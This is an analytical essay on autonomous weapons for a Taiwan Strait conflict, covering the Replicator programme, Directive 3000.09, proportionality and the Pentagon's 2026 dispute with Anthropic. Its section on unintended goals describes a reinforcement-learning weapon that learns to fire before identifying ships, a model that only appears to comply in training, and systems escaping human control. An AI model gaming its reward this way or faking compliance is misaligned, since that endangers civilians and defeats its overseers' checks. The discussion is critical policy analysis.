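The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometres wide, so this drone would get roughly a seventh of the way across. In 2023, Chinese scientists reported a battery that stores 711 watt-hours per kilogram. A battery of this type with the same weight would extend the drone's range to about 71 kilometres, but Rosenbach, Lee and Russell expect affordable mass production to be many years or even decades away.

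The example shows more about small electric aircraft than about AI. The 3,000 watts cover both flight and computing, and flight probably takes most of the power. If the computer used 100 watts, removing it would add only about a minute in the air. A remotely piloted drone of the same design would have nearly the same range. Boats and fuel-powered fixed-wing drones can go much further, so poor batteries are a weak reason to expect all autonomous weapons to take five years.

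### What Replicator bought

Much of the practical hope in the Belfer Center report rests on the Replicator Initiative, which Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 as deputy secretary of defence. She wanted the Pentagon to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within two years. Replicator was a way to buy from industry faster and did not create a new agency or weapon. *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, her speechwriter at the Pentagon, explains how it worked.

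The army, navy and air force ran their own purchases, while the Defense Innovation Unit, which Rosenbach had helped to establish, brought the offices together to remove obstacles. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the services each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a military need. Identifying needs and choosing systems can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials did much of this work at the same time, sometimes on a single secure call, and Hicks approved the first systems in under four months. Funding the initiative, which was to cost about $1 billion over two years, was harder. Congress passed the first year's defence budget six months late, so officials had to look for money in underspent accounts.

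By November 2024 the Pentagon had engaged more than 500 firms and given contracts to over 30 hardware and software companies, three-quarters of which were not traditional defence contractors. Rosenbach has favoured this kind of cooperation with commercial technology firms since his time under Carter, and he, Lee and Russell call Replicator "an important milestone". The figures show only that the Pentagon can bring in new suppliers quickly. They don't measure how well the weapons work, and officials had not disclosed how autonomous any of them were.

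Rosenbach, Lee and Russell set three conditions for using autonomous weapons successfully around Taiwan. Military planners need concepts of operations, which are detailed plans for how and where to use the weapons and against what. American industry has to produce many more of the weapons, and the armed forces have to store them in the region before a war begins. Without the plans, the services may not know what to order and commanders may not trust what they get. Rosenbach and Giannone later applied similar reasoning to countries when they ranked the adoption of AI above patents.

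Hicks and Sherman say Replicator was still on schedule when they left the Pentagon in January 2025. A former Defense Innovation Unit official later said that the armed forces had received "hundreds" of systems by June 2025 and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether the Pentagon met its deadline of the end of August. It probably did not, because deliveries would have had to rise very sharply over the summer, but secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Replicator then passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, and *The Wall Street Journal* cited delays as one reason for the move.

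They nevertheless consider Replicator a turning point in how the Pentagon buys weapons. They are judging their own work, but they have some evidence. The Trump administration kept the initiative while rejecting many of its predecessor's others. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said his forces were using Replicator in live exercises, which suggests some progress on concepts of operations.

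The Pentagon's request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group also rose from $225 million for fiscal year 2026 to $55 billion for 2027, according to a speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. By comparison, the American Security Project's *Unmanned Vehicle “Hellscape” Will Play a Crucial Role* had suggested that Replicator needed about $2 billion more to be of real use in Taiwan. It noted that Ukraine was losing as many as 10,000 drones a month in 2023, a rate at which the whole Replicator fleet might have lasted only weeks.

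### Simpler weapons, and perhaps Taiwanese ones

Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, propose a defence that would work under heavy jamming with much less sophisticated AI. They work at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and borrow the word "hellscape" from Admiral Paparo. In their plan, drones, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles start attacking the invasion fleet about 80 kilometres from Taiwan. These weapons need only the fleet's rough location, because they attack any ship they meet. Closer in, minefields slow the landing craft while drones lay new mines to replace those that China clears. Over the last five kilometres, soldiers can see the landing craft and pick targets for small drones, which continue towards them even if jamming cuts the link.

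Some of these weapons are hardly more advanced than a mine. An underwater vehicle could let a set number of ships pass before exploding, to improve its chance of hitting a valuable one. A drone boat could search a fixed area and attack whatever its sensors found. The boat would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, since nobody selects its target, but it would not need the understanding of a battle that Rosenbach, Lee and Russell expect at level five. Pettyjohn and Campbell therefore support the claim that weapons must work without a link, but not that this requires such advanced AI.

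But simple weapons waste more of their attacks. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 cheap attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships, and the drones alone would hit only two or three. China has more than 140 major surface warships. Better target selection might improve these results, so there is still a case for more capable AI. The calculation also supports Rosenbach, Lee and Russell's view that autonomous weapons cannot replace traditional ones.

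Pettyjohn and Campbell think the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States. Unless American troops were stationed on the island, their drones would have to come from further away, which would make them more expensive and less numerous. Storing American weapons in the region reduces this problem, but weapons already on Taiwan would avoid it. Taiwan is not ready either, because it can make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. It hopes to reach 180,000 by 2028.

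Less than two of the five years have passed, so it is too early to say that Rosenbach, Lee and Russell were wrong about the timetable. The Pentagon was already testing fully autonomous weapons by March 2026, according to the introduction to the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). In April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part" of American warfare (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). But Caine was describing the future, and a weapon in testing may still be years from regular service.

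The Pentagon was also still working out procedures for allowing different levels of autonomy according to risk, as its technology chief, Emil Michael, explained in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In August 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether AI could transform the American military in the near future, especially where it must control physical systems. An estimate of 2030 or later still looks reasonable for large numbers of level five weapons, but it is probably too late for simpler weapons that attack any ship in a set area. Taiwan or the United States might have these simpler weapons anywhere near 2027.

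## How Rosenbach treats the safety of military AI

A weapon that chooses its own targets may sink a hospital ship instead of a warship. In their Belfer Center report on Taiwan, Rosenbach, Lee and Russell want the Pentagon to reduce this danger with accurate models, good records and military lawyers who help train the software. They do not expect anyone to be able to explain why a fully autonomous weapon fired.

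### Accuracy before explanation

Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, passes data through many layers of numbers adjusted during training. Usually no single number stands for an idea such as "frigate". Rosenbach, Lee and Russell conclude that a model good enough for a fully autonomous weapon will be too complex for humans to understand the reasons for its outputs. A simpler model could be explainable, but they expect it to make more mistakes. They put accuracy and traceability before explainability because these mistakes can kill civilians.

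Traceability lets investigators follow the data, algorithms and final choices behind an attack. If a weapon sank a ferry full of civilians, the records would show which software it was running, what its sensors detected and that the model misclassified the ferry as a troop carrier, but not which features of the ferry caused the error. That gap is serious if thousands of weapons use the same model, because commanders would not know which other ships were in danger.

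There is still a reasonable case for the ranking. Soldiers often give poor accounts of why they fired, and a weapon that often made mistakes but could explain them would be worse than one that rarely made mistakes but could not. But Rosenbach, Lee and Russell offer little evidence that making a system more accurate has to make it less explainable. They cite one survey of the field and note that operators of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems often do not fully understand the systems' decisions. Patriot is not a reassuring example, because Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing all three crew members.

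The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her case is strongest for data that fit in a table. For example, a few simple rules about age and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as a secret commercial formula that American courts used. She also describes image-recognition networks that explain their identification of a bird by showing similar parts of birds from their training pictures, with little loss of accuracy. A weapon might explain its identification of a destroyer in the same way. It is much less clear that this would work for inferring a crew's intentions, which Rosenbach, Lee and Russell expect the most advanced weapons they describe to do. The trade-off may therefore exist for those weapons, but it does not hold in general.

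Explanations also matter to military lawyers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, legal reviews of autonomous weapons depend critically on whether the software is predictable, explainable and traceable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) and wants Congress to require proof of explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract.

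Accuracy is also hard to establish without realistic tests, and the synthetic data developers will need may not provide them. A generative adversarial network imitates real examples, so its output resembles what intelligence agencies have already seen and may be a poor guide to a navy that has started to disguise its ships. If developers train and test a model on the same kind of synthetic data, it can score very well and still fail in battle. An explanation of the model's output might reveal the problem early, for instance by showing that the model was recognising some trace of the generator instead of the ship.

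Rosenbach, Lee and Russell recommend human oversight of synthetic data, continued testing in real environments, and backup models in case the main one fails. They also discuss liquid neural networks, which they say change their settings during use. In research at MIT, such networks helped drones find objects in a winter forest after learning to find them in summer. This adaptability would be valuable in a war, but a test before launch is a weaker guarantee of how a model will behave if it keeps adapting afterwards.

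### Building the law of war into a model

A weapon out of radio contact would have to apply the law of armed conflict by itself. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell therefore want lawyers, engineers and experienced targeting specialists to label its training data and judge its simulated attacks. This would build the Pentagon's interpretation of the law into the software. Few people have the skills for this work, because most military lawyers have little regular experience choosing targets.

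Distinction, the duty to tell military targets from civilians and their property, is the easiest principle to train. A model would study labelled ships, real and synthetic, and decide in simulations which ones it could attack. Software would grade those decisions, and the model would learn from the grades. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell think this is simpler at sea than in a city because merchant ships would probably leave the area. However, in their own scenarios, the strait is full of fishing boats from China's maritime militia and civilian ferries that can carry troops, so a ship's appearance may be a poor guide to its role.

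The principle of necessity allows only attacks that serve a legitimate military purpose, and precaution requires all feasible steps to spare civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians relative to the expected military advantage. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, only harm that is "both expected and not too remote" counts. Commanders now apply these principles target by target. With fully autonomous weapons, developers would make much of that judgement in advance, for every weapon that used their model.

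Rosenbach, Lee and Russell give the example of an attack on a Chinese command centre in a city. A swarm of autonomous weapons has a 90% chance of destroying it but would cause 100 civilian casualties. Crewed aircraft have a 60% chance and would cause half as many, but the attacker would lose several pilots. If commanders repeated the attack until it worked, with the same odds and harm each time, the aircraft would cause fewer civilian casualties on average, even though the swarm looks more efficient.

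| | Swarm | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attack | 90% | 60% |
| Civilian casualties per attack | 100 | 50 |
| Average number of attacks needed | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Average civilian casualties by the time the centre is destroyed | 111 | 83 |
| American pilots lost per attack | None | Several |

There may be no time for a second attack, though, and the law sets no exchange rate between pilots, time and civilians. A model that made this choice would need something like one. Suppose it gives the command centre a value of V and counts each civilian casualty as a cost of 1. Leaving the pilots out, it prefers the swarm when:

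0.9V − 100 > 0.6V − 50, which means V > 167 (rounded)

Developers who trained the model to choose the swarm would in effect be deciding that the command centre was worth more than 167 civilian casualties. Counting the pilots would lower that figure.

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell admit that proportionality is hard to measure this way. They compare it to weighing apples against oranges, because nobody can quantify military advantage, and they note that the law mostly uses qualitative standards to avoid fixed ratios. Lawyers could label thousands of simulated attacks without writing down a ratio, but a model trained on those labels would probably learn an implied one. Engineers can test a model for consistency more thoroughly than they can test a commander, but the model would repeat a bad judgement in every weapon that used it.

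They wrongly call one technical obstacle, giving different outputs for identical inputs, "a defining feature of all AI systems". An ordinary image classifier usually gives the same answer to the same picture. A more serious problem is that a small change in the picture can change the answer.

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell do not say which attack the law would favour, or whether it would require commanders to use autonomous weapons that were much more precise than aircraft. In their example, humans also choose between the swarm and the aircraft before launch. A harder test of full autonomy would be a swarm that arrived to find 200 civilians instead of 100 and could not ask for new orders.

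### From Carter's directive to the rules of 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter signed the original version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as deputy secretary of defence. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and subjects some autonomous weapons to a special review.

In 2016, when Rosenbach was his chief of staff, Carter said that "there will never be true autonomy" in the use of force because humans would be in the loop. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell treat this as confirming the directive, which they say did not specifically authorise lethal action without human oversight. But the directive did not forbid it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities when the department revised the directive in January 2023, says in *Autonomous Weapon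 Systems* (2025) that people often cite an American requirement for a human in the loop that "doesn't even exist". Carter's remark was a prediction or a promise, and he had already signed the procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

The 2023 revision left the core of the policy unchanged, according to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). It added the department's ethical principles for AI. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The department's research chief joins them for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. Operators also need training and an interface they can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*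 (2026). Such an interface helps them use the weapon but does not explain the model's choices.

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell call this process "rigorous". They do not mention that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly qualify. The Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review, so the process had no track record at that point. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell expect the president to make the final decision on using such weapons against China. That would be a strong check, but the directive does not require it.

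Another safeguard conflicts with their main reason for wanting full autonomy. The 2023 directive requires that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts behaving in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot receive an order to stop. Developers could limit how far it travels and how long it searches for targets, but those limits would not correct a mistake inside the permitted area.

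In June 2026 President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, asking how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 rules may still be in force.

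### An arms race that could favour China

Rosenbach, Lee and Russell say that Replicator will fuel a security dilemma between the United States and China. China could respond to American autonomous weapons with its own, more drone defences or more conventional arms. It has lower production costs and a huge commercial drone industry, so it might win a contest of numbers even if American weapons were better. They add that China's "consistent disregard for international law" would help it, but give no evidence about Chinese conduct with autonomous weapons.

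They nevertheless advise Washington to field the weapons "rapidly and responsibly". They reason that military advantages never last and that Beijing will probably make autonomous weapons central to any operation against Taiwan. If China is going to build them anyway, American restraint would achieve little, but American deployment would also do little to cause the race they warn about. Their advice depends on how strongly China reacts to American actions, which they do not estimate.

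The evidence on Chinese reactions is suggestive at best. China displayed a microwave weapon for use against drones at an airshow in November 2024, about 15 months after the Pentagon announced Replicator. Work on the weapon could easily have started before that announcement, since drones were already transforming the war in Ukraine. In June 2024, analysts told the South China Morning Post that Chinese drones could counter an American "hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait. Their comments show that Chinese experts were paying attention, but not that Beijing had changed its plans.

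Rosenbach, Lee and Russell mention that security dilemmas are less severe when defence is easier than attack, but they do not apply this to the choice of weapons. Sea mines and short-range drones based in Taiwan would threaten an invasion fleet but not the Chinese mainland, so they should alarm Beijing less than long-range autonomous weapons. However, Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and might object to any weapons there.

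Washington has since moved faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to reach initial capability by October 2027. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which will be difficult if Rosenbach, Lee and Russell are right about Chinese production costs.

They point to a non-binding American-led declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by March 2024, but do not discuss a treaty. A country that expects to lose an arms race has a good reason to want a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for one, called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. A national policy is also easy to change, as the order of June 2026 showed. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed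 banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limiting the rest.

The main objection is that inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. A software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight. China told United Nations talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off. Such a ban would restrict almost nothing that either side plans to build. The Red Cross proposal is more useful because it could still permit autonomous attacks on warships, which are most of what Taiwan's defenders need.

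Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a domestic law giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. The law would exempt urgent defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule. A weapon cut off from its operators by jamming could not comply, so using it in the Taiwan Strait would require a waiver or an exemption.

### Error and unintended goals

The dangers that Rosenbach, Lee and Russell discuss are mistakes, unlawful attacks and escalation. AI safety researchers also worry about capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend or that escape human control. The 2012 directive also took the narrower view, aiming to prevent "unintended engagements" from causes including human error, malfunctions, bad code and enemy cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

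Reinforcement learning, a training method that Rosenbach, Lee and Russell describe, can produce unintended goals. A model tries different actions, and developers reward the results they want. Suppose it earns points for sinking enemy ships and loses points for hitting any ship it has identified as civilian. It might learn to fire before looking closely, because it loses no points for hitting a civilian ship it has not identified. Tests with the same scoring would not reveal the problem, because the model would do very well on them. This concern therefore strengthens the case for understanding what a model has learned. Rosenbach, Lee and Russell want a weapon's decisions to align with its commanders' orders, but they do not consider a model that only appears to comply during training.

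A small drone that escaped control could do only limited harm before its battery ran out. The danger is greater with software that coordinates a swarm, as they want their most advanced weapons to do, or that chooses targets for many other weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more of this software under the rules for autonomous weapons.

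### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Rosenbach has called for regulating technology companies, mostly through rules on personal data and foreign bots, though the Index criticized Europe's data rules. In 2026 the Pentagon faced a different problem when a supplier wanted to restrict how the government used the company's AI.

Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling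 still stood in mid-November. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The June memorandum requires agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. According to Mondaq, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The government has a real interest in this control, because a supplier that switched off a model during a war could endanger troops. But a supplier may know more than its customer about where a model is unreliable. A contract that lets the company warn the Pentagon, but not shut the system down, would address both concerns.

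A promise not to use Claude in autonomous weapons would also need a definition of them, and Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagree about what the term means. The Pentagon's definition is broader than what Rosenbach, Lee and Russell call "fully autonomous", so a ban on fully autonomous weapons in their sense might not cover some weapons that the Pentagon calls autonomous.
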